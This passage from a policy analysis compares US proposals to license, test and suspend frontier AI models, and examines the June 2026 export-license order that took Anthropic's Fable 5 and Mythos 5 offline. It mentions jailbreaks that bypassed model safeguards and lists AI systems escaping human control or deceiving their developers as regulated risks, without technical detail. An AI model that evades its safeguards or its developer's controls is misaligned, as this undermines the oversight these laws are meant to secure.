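The agency could also change a model's tier. Each year it would review the thresholds for high concern and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted it to also consider whether each threshold was still necessary, so that it would relax outdated ones. A model that had been lawful without a permit might need one after a change. A grandfather clause would exempt systems that existed when the law took effect, but it might not cover models released later.

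Section 6 would make stricter rules quick to adopt and hard to overturn. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can reject new agency rules, and major rules normally take effect only after 60 days. The administrator could skip this delay to reduce or contain a major security risk. The bill expressly preserves Congress's power to pass a resolution of disapproval, so Chilson's claim that it tried to exempt the administrator from the act is overstated.

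Chilson had a stronger case against the bill's next paragraph, which he quoted in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. After Congress rejects a rule, an agency cannot ordinarily issue another that is substantially the same. Under the bill, changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent would make a rule different enough. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 operations, the agency could issue a new rule with a threshold of 1.2 x 10^24. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson here and wanted the paragraph removed.

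A judge could set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only with clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Evidence that strong would be hard to find because, as Amodei had told the Senate, the field's tests are unreliable.

### The test case, from November to the following June

To release its model in January, the developer in the test case would have had to apply for a deployment permit by about November 1, giving the panel until December 31 to decide. The developer would already have permits for the hardware, the training and the weights. Suppose the panel required outside testers to attack the safeguards regularly, and the developer complied.

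On June 10, the researchers publish their method for bypassing the safeguards. The agency checks the permit and finds no violation of its conditions. The developer disputes how serious the problem is. The agency can warn it, but nothing in Mowshowitz's account would let the agency suspend the permit at this stage.

A cooperative developer might retrain the model to resist the attack. If the agency considered that a substantial change, the repaired version would need its own deployment permit. The agency could take until August 19 to decide on an application filed on June 20, and customers would keep using the flawed version in the meantime. The bill needs a fast way to approve safety repairs, and the fast track, with its list of specialized tools, does not appear to provide one.

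The administrator could instead treat the researchers' findings as an emergency and suspend the permit on June 10. The order would lapse around August 10 unless the president approved it, by Green-Lowe's account, or could last until December 10, by Chilson's. If the president declared an emergency on June 10, the suspension could last until the following June, or longer if Congress agreed. The service would be off while the two sides argued about whether the danger was ever imminent. A more careful administrator might use the emergency power to require precautions, such as blocking requests related to hacking, and leave the rest of the service running.

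If the developer had published the weights in January, officials could still use the emergency powers on some of the copies. They could seize weights held in the United States or issue restraining orders against people they could name, but people abroad could ignore the orders.

The bill would also hold developers strictly liable for damage, except in cases of genuine mistakes, and would allow private lawsuits against them. Releasing a model as open source would not be a defense.

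### The 2025 rewrite

On April 29, 2025, the Center for AI Policy released a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. According to the center (2025), the bill kept a dedicated agency, now called the Frontier AI Administration, along with deployment permits, security rules for data centers, emergency powers and liability rules.

The new bill would cover far fewer developers. The 2024 tiers began at 10^24 operations, but the new version would exempt any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training and anyone building narrow AI with limited applications. A company's spending is fairly easy to check. But as chips and algorithms improve, $1 billion buys a more capable model, so a model as capable as one that once required a permit could later be built without one.

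Private auditors replaced the judges and their scores. They would certify that a model had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe, and the agency would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. This partly answers Russell's warning that no government body could match the companies' resources, since the agency would not have to do all the testing itself. How well the audits worked would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditors.

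The Center for AI Policy's announcement mentions permits only for deploying a model, not for training one or holding its weights. It also describes security standards for data centers, including checks on customers. If the center dropped the permits for training and holding weights, it gave up the most direct way to stop a developer from using a suspended model internally.

The announcement offers only the emergency powers for a model already in use. The developer in the test case might therefore either keep its permit or face a national emergency, as under the 2024 bill. The new emergency provisions would improve on that bill by compensating "innocent parties." A developer that had broken no rule would have a good claim to compensation, as would a business that had built its work around the model. Officials could be more careful about suspending a model on weak evidence if the government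 might have to pay, but they could also hesitate when the evidence was strong.

The Center for AI Policy conceded that the 2025 bill was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress that year. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the center still called the bill roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity, and offered to help any office that wanted to introduce only part of it.

The center soon shut down for lack of funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, blames the center for hiring mistakes, among other things, but also blames funders for setting an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and preferring to pay for research. The closure left the most detailed licensing bill without the people who had written it and were promoting it to Congress.

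### Gladstone AI's Action Plan

In its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated March 11, the Center for AI Policy said its bill corresponded to Line of Effort 4 of the Action Plan, a 284-page report by the firm Gladstone AI. Gladstone had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs for the report.

The center praised Gladstone's plan as a whole but did not agree with every suggestion in it. The plan and the center's bill therefore probably share an outline, in which a new agency issues permits and has emergency powers. This similarity does not show which of Gladstone's permits officials could suspend, or on what grounds. Green-Lowe and Chilson argued about the time limits in the center's bill, and there is no reason to assume that Gladstone proposed the same ones.

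### ControlAI's licenses and shutdown board

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposed that one body license AI models and another have the power to shut them down. The group's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that Congress turn the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, into an independent regulator. Commissioners from both parties would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it.

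The regulator would issue three licenses:

- A training license, for models above 10^25 operations. Applicants would need plans for reducing risk and for shutting down a system that became too dangerous.
- A compute license, for cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and know their customers.
- An application license, for developers who build products on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for and which sectors would use it.

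The compute threshold for data centers is a thousand times lower than the reporting threshold in the Romney group's bill. A data center at the threshold would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training license. The rule would therefore cover many facilities too small to train a frontier model alone in a reasonable time, although a developer might combine several of them.

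ControlAI does not give grounds or a procedure for suspending any of the three licenses. It would instead create an AI Security Board of experts with "the power to order the shutdown of dangerous AI models or applications." Because an order would depend on danger, the board could act against a developer that had broken no rule. This power would have a similar effect to the 2026 kill switch bill, which involves no license. In the test case, the board could order the model shut down in June if it believed the researchers. The plan does not define "dangerous," set a time limit or mention a hearing or an appeal.

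Because the license is separate from the shutdown order, the board could shut down one model while its developer kept its training license and started on the next. A law based on this plan would need to specify whether a shutdown also suspends the license, and what the developer must do to get the model or the license restored.

The application license would allow a narrower response. If a model was safe in a tutoring product but dangerous in a tool for testing network security, a regulator with the power to suspend licenses could suspend only the tool's license. That works when the danger comes from the product, but it would not help in the test case, where the weakness is in the underlying model and could affect every product built on it.

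The regulator could also enforce bans on certain abilities, even in models too small to need a license. The bans would cover surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping an assigned environment and improving other AI systems. A developer that used its model to help write the code for the next one might break the last rule, depending on how the regulator defined "improve." These bans would provide clearer grounds for a shutdown than the word "dangerous," but they would also restrict much more ordinary research.

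### Smith's conditions for keeping a license

Smith's 2024 scheme of separate licenses for hardware, training and deployment comes closest to making an ordinary suspension work, although Smith does not describe one. His article discusses how a company would keep a license as well as how it would get one. In one version, a developer would get a single license before starting and would have to meet requirements throughout training and deployment "to maintain that license," which implies that the developer could lose it.

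Smith would require licensed developers to protect model weights from hackers and from their own staff. They would have to evaluate the model at regular intervals during training, again before release, and continuously afterward. They might also have to monitor users' prompts and the model's answers, and report and address new dangers.

That last requirement would change the outcome of the test case. Once the researchers published their findings in June, the developer would have to address them. If it refused, it would violate its license, and the agency would have grounds to suspend the license without declaring an emergency or proving that the original release was a mistake. The dispute would then be about whether the repair was good enough. A developer that tried in good faith to fix the model and failed would be a harder case, and the license would need to state whether effort was sufficient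 or the model had to be safe.

Separate licenses would also let an agency choose how much activity to stop. Suspending the deployment license would shut down the service, while suspending the training license would prevent work on a successor. Suspending a data center's license could be much more disruptive, because other customers might be using the same machines. It would make sense mainly when the problem was with the data center itself, for instance if thieves could access the model weights.

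Smith considered the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new body as possible regulators, and thought speed might be the most important quality in whichever one Congress chose. He did not propose a procedure for acting quickly. Unless Congress wrote one, the default procedure in section 558(c) would apply.

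## OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 proposals

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation of frontier AI eight days apart in June 2026. OpenAI wanted the government to test the most capable models before release but let developers decide whether to release them. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, even one already in use. Neither company proposed a license for developers.

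### OpenAI's evaluator

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposed that Congress turn into federal law the requirements shared by three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect unreleased weights and hire an independent auditor every year. The federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks, leaving states free to regulate other matters, such as child safety.

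OpenAI also wanted Congress to make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, permanent and to give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains.

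CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risk, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to deploy the model. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI did not suggest how long the deadline should be or define "most capable."

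Releasing a model without submitting it would presumably be unlawful. But a developer that submitted its model would face only a waiting period, lasting until the evaluation ended or the deadline passed. No official could block the release, and the government would have no license to suspend afterward. Even the Romney group's bill, which had already dropped the license, would have let an official prohibit a release during a 90-day review.

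OpenAI argued that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper," and that a new institution should take on duties gradually. A young agency with immature tests will make mistakes, and a mistaken veto would keep a useful product from everyone, but Congress could keep the veto and allow quick appeals. OpenAI's position also fits poorly with its statement that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone," must set the rules, because its plan would let a company decide by itself whether to release a model that government testers had warned about.

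In 2023, Altman asked the Senate for independent audits, tests that models would have to pass, and an agency that could revoke licenses. OpenAI's 2026 plan kept the audits and tests but dropped the licenses and the pass-or-fail standard for the tests.

The government would have more power as a customer. OpenAI proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. But the rule would require only that a system be evaluated, so a model with alarming results could still qualify.

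### Objections to OpenAI's plan

Khan (2026) criticized the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, saying that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is "not really a gate." A developer that ignored CAISI would face bad publicity and possible lawsuits. Khan thought this could work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because holding a developer liable after a biological attack does not undo the attack.

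OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows the weakness of testing without a veto. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could end up in the same position.

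The deadline would weaken the system most when CAISI was busiest. If several companies submitted models at once, some might reach the public before CAISI had finished testing them. Khan recommended funding CAISI to match its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it ran late. Khan also acknowledged the value of not giving a single government censor the power to block a release.

Congress can quickly preempt state laws, such as the California law that was already in force. CAISI, however, would need years to develop ways to measure some of the dangers, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Khan warned of a period with no state rules and no working federal ones. OpenAI partly anticipated this by calling for preemption only with the "comprehensive federal framework in place," but did not say whether "in place" meant that Congress had passed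 the law or that CAISI was ready to test models.

Khan also objected that OpenAI never defined "severe risk," though several of its proposed duties depend on the term. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of the incidents the law covered.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, questioned OpenAI's sincerity, pointing to its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That reply does not explain why OpenAI would oppose state audit requirements when it had endorsed a national one.

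### Whom Anthropic would cover, and who would test

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed regulation modeled on the FAA. He wrote that if a model did not meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety."

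Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that models should have to pass safety tests before release. In the essay, he wrote that Anthropic had then focused on transparency laws because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. He thought the evidence had since become undeniable, citing how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could threaten cybersecurity.

Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal and Romney bills, but the financial thresholds would exempt a small company even if it found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the computing power needed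 to train dangerous models fell.

The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the use of AI to automate research in ways that worsen the other three. Developers would test for each and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, when they released a substantially more capable model or one with substantially weaker safeguards.

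Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted risk report, and would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions.

Anthropic acknowledged that a mature field of independent evaluators did not yet exist. It also worried that developers would choose the most lenient ones, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar plan for private assessors, thought a government agency might do the evaluations faster and more independently, since there were only about five frontier labs to assess.

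### What the government could stop

Anthropic offered policymakers a menu of enforcement options. In the main one, a government agency would review the published reports and could act on any of four grounds, which the framework calls violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
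- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed," posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four categories, even with their safeguards.

The last ground would let the agency act against a developer that had followed every procedure but still released a dangerous model. Altman did not address this situation in his 2023 testimony.

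The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. "In extreme cases," it could seek to restrict access to models already deployed. Anthropic also proposed civil penalties for failing to evaluate models, publish a safety framework or report incidents. These penalties would rise with repeated violations and the company's global revenue, but Anthropic gave no amounts.

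The company suggested several ways to restrain the agency. One would require the agency to sue and let a court impose the remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could fast-track the case or allow a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another would let developers challenge the agency's remedies through expedited judicial review.

The agency might also be limited to the listed violations and unable to act on its own assessment of risk. Amodei wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions, and this rule would make it harder for an official to invent a danger as a pretext for punishing a company. It would also restrict honest officials. If intelligence agencies learned that attackers were using a model in a way its evaluator had missed, the regulator could not act on that information until the evaluator or the developer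 accepted it.

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models.

### License, veto or withdrawal

Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could lawfully release a model without government approval as long as it met its testing and publication duties. The framework has no equivalent of the FAA's certificate for a new type of plane, although Amodei's comparison with airplanes suggests such a license.

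Amodei's essay describes a veto, with the government able to block a model's deployment after a third party has assessed it. The framework's text supports a veto less clearly. Developers would engage evaluators "regularly," which need not mean before every release, and the danger-based ground for government action applies to models "as deployed." A court might read that phrase to include the form in which a developer plans to release a model. To give the agency a dependable veto, Congress would have to write that reading into the law and require an evaluation before release.

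The power to restrict a model after release is the clearest, and it works like a stop order. The ban on further models is closer to suspending a company's general license, because new frontier releases would be unlawful until the developer fixed the problem, even if the next model was safe. But the developer never held a license, so it could not claim the warning that section 558(c) gives license holders. Its protection would come from whichever court procedures Congress chose.

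OpenAI proposed that CAISI certify outside evaluators, and Anthropic suggested exploring a licensing system for them. A certificate counts as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act, so an agency would normally have to warn an evaluator before withdrawing its certificate. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer that relied on a disqualified evaluator could itself be in violation.

The companies also disagreed about preempting state law. Anthropic opposed any preemption unless Congress enacted a law at least as strong as its own proposal, and even then wanted preemption limited to the functions the federal law covered. That would reduce the risk of the gap Khan saw in OpenAI's plan.

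### Rules for a handful of companies

Anthropic's thresholds would cover only a handful of companies, mostly Anthropic and its competitors. Khan's markup lists risk reports among the documents Anthropic already produces under its own safety policy, so a law requiring them would probably cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that had never produced them.

Covering only a few companies is not a serious flaw in itself. Witnesses in 2023 wanted regulation to fall on the leading developers and spare startups, and Anthropic's models would be subject to every rule. Under one of the framework's optional safeguards, Congress could also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. There is more reason to be suspicious of one company's influence over those standards, whether that company is Anthropic or OpenAI. Khan warned that if developers helped CAISI write its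 benchmarks, even a neutral law could become "an industry regime."

Critics raised the same concern in September, when Amodei proposed slowing the development of frontier models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had long advocated regulation despite accusations of regulatory capture. He also committed the company, whatever its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That commitment burdens Anthropic but leaves open who should write the rules for other companies.

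### The draft bill and the November proposals

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. The company said the draft represented the June proposals, but its reported terms are narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), federal officials could keep a model off the market or out of use only when it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

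The June framework had required that a risk be "significant," but not that it be "imminent." A model that could help attackers cause a disaster next year might meet the earlier standard but not the later one. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

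On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how intelligent their systems could become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). An agreement among labs would not by itself create a license that the government could suspend.

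The same day, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. These limits would apply while a company was developing a model, a stage that the June framework covered mainly through reporting and security duties. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

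### The test case under both plans

Under OpenAI's plan, the developer in the test case would have submitted its model to CAISI before releasing it in January. CAISI might have found the weakness and recommended a repair, but the developer could have published that advice and still released the model unchanged. If CAISI had run out of time, the developer would have released the model without a completed evaluation.

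When researchers showed in June that users could bypass the model's safeguards, the developer might have to report an incident, depending on how Congress defined the term. CAISI could recommend a repair but could not order one or shut the service down. Federal agencies could keep using the model because it had undergone an evaluation. If someone later used the model in an attack, the victims might be able to sue.

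Anthropic's plan would allow a stronger response, but perhaps a slow one. The researchers' demonstration would not clearly count as a "critical safety incident," which Anthropic defined to include stolen weights, actual catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer. The developer might therefore not have to report it within 15 days. If the developer published its last risk report with the model in January, the next would not be due until July.

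If Congress barred the agency from relying on its own assessment, the agency could not act on the researchers' findings alone. The independent evaluator or the developer would first have to conclude that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The developer disputes the severity, so the evaluator's opinion would probably determine whether the agency could act. The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on the developer's next model. It could restrict the current model only by showing that the case was extreme. If the agency had to sue, users would normally keep their access until a court ruled, unless the danger was imminent enough to justify a temporary order.

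Under Anthropic's plan, a cooperative developer could release a repaired version quickly, because stronger safeguards alone would not trigger a new system card and no one would have to approve the update. Under OpenAI's plan, the speed of a repair would depend on which changes Congress decided should require a new evaluation.

If the developer had published the weights in January, neither plan would provide a way to retrieve the copies. Anthropic's framework has no separate rule for releasing weights. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could have warned against publishing them, but the developer could have done so anyway.

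## The June 2026 export license order and voluntary federal review

Two days after Anthropic published its plan for letting the government stop dangerous models, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline. It did so by requiring a license under export law, which Congress wrote to control what Americans send abroad. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. Critics from several political camps concluded that the United States now licensed frontier AI in practice, although no statute provided for it.

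### A voluntary order

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared federal review of new AI models to drug approval. A company cannot lawfully sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a review that worked the same way would have been a license in the strict sense.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, was much milder. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order told agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under it, developers could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model," give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than that.

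Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a very similar order because of concerns about stifling innovation. The only substantive difference Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found was that the rejected draft would have given the government 90 days.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing, which covers only what "this section" authorizes. The disclaimer does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days after the order.

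### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations for defending computer networks.

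Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice," Lutnick wrote, Anthropic needed an individual license before providing either model to any destination in the world or any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

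Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. That evening it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

### Two accounts of one flaw

Administration officials presented the order as a last resort. One told Politico that it came "after begging them for hours to work with us," a remark quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon."

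Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new frontier releases. It did not say whether officials had first asked it to withdraw the model.

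Anthropic later tested the claim and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

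This is good evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable that they could not have gotten elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and only on the tasks in one report. An official on that Friday afternoon could reasonably fear that the same technique would also work on harder tasks that Fable could do and weaker models could not. Anthropic said the technique was too narrow for that. In late July, Rasser still found it unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims, so outsiders could not judge how large the danger had been.

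Some observers suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute. If the officials accurately described how long they spent asking for a voluntary fix, that is evidence against retaliation. But they also seemed uninterested in other models with similar abilities, which supports the suspicion.

### How a letter created a license requirement

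The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what Americans may send abroad and to whom. Ordinarily a company can look up whether its product needs a license. But the bureau can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a license for a particular export.

The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A public rule often follows. The June letter was broader than earlier ones because it covered every foreign national.

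The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a Bureau of Industry and Security regulation on military intelligence, which allows an "is informed" letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries. The government could argue that those services can pose as customers anywhere, but that argument only weakly supports a ban on serving ordinary customers in countries such as Canada. The regulation also requires officials to review license applications with a "presumption of denial," so Anthropic could apply but was unlikely to get a license.

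The other ground is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The commerce secretary can impose interim controls on them, including by informing a person that a license is required. But the statute applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that must include a public comment period. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to rescind the requirement.

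Lutnick's order initially worked like a stop order, making a lawful activity unlawful overnight. It did not suspend a license, because Anthropic had needed no export license for its models until June 12 and held none. From then on the arrangement looked more like licensing, since Anthropic could apply for permission and Commerce would decide. But it ended like a stop order, when Commerce dropped the requirement and Anthropic again needed no license.

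### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export," and it can happen in a conversation. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

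A chipmaker can comply with such a rule because it knows its engineers and customers, but a chatbot company mostly doesn't know who its customers are. As the R Street Institute points out, people sign up for a hosted model with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality, and they can disguise their location with cheap software. An American user could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Lutnick's letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

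Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. With more notice, the company might have kept the service running for customers whose staff it could verify. Mythos 5 had few users, all known to Anthropic, but many organizations employ foreign nationals.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

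### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a person in Canada types a question to Fable, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had to treat that exchange as an export for its letter to cover ordinary customers.

The department's past advice suggests otherwise. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau did not treat remote access to software as an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the bureau already had that power.

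*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, considers replies the government might make, including one based on distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, then access might amount to releasing the technology. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write readable source code, which is converted into the object code that computers run and that is mostly unreadable to people. A determined engineer can work backward from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that if this laborious process doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one.

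Rozenshtein suggested a better theory for the government. The export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so if a model's answer helps someone build a controlled cyberweapon, the answer might be an export. That would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify cutting off a Canadian who wants help with a contract, unless the safeguards were so weak that any user could get the dangerous answers. The legal dispute therefore depends on the dispute about the jailbreak. Lutnick had also placed the requirement on the models without naming any controlled item that they would help to build.

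Giving a foreign national a copy of a model's weights fits the deemed-export rule quite well, because the weights are the model itself. President Biden's administration had written a rule controlling the export of some model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. A control on weights alone would have affected some Anthropic employees and almost none of the company's customers.

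On balance, the government had a plausible claim to control who could handle the weights. Its claim to control who could use the service was weak, but nearly all of the order's practical effect depended on it.

### Notice, courts and the Legion suit

Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the Commerce Department's export control functions, including orders like this one, from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two exceptions elsewhere in the statute. The act therefore did not require Commerce to propose a rule and wait for comments. Even if Anthropic had held a license, it could not have claimed the written warning and chance to comply that section 558(c) gives other license holders. A company also cannot use the act to ask a court to set the decision aside as arbitrary.

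An earlier export statute had a similar exemption. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) described licensing decisions under that statute as "final and unreviewable."

The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act probably leaves some room for a lawsuit. It covers only functions that Commerce exercises "under this subchapter," so a plaintiff can argue that the department acted outside the statute altogether. Constitutional claims do not depend on the Administrative Procedure Act. The export control statute itself requires a comment period for identifying emerging technologies, so an exemption from another act does not remove that requirement.

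Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, lost access to the model because its developers work from Canada, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded the export control statute and that no existing control classification covers access to a model in the cloud.

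Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials," which the law behind most US economic sanctions protects from government control. Section 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds for the June order, says that the secretary may not use it to control technology described in the same part of the sanctions law. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack, which is not quite right for the June order. If a court agreed that a model's answers are informational materials, section 4817 would be a doubtful ground for the order, and Commerce would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule.

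Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick might send the same letter again. The underlying question is whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a hosted American model, which Rasser still described as unsettled in late July.

### The terms of Fable's return

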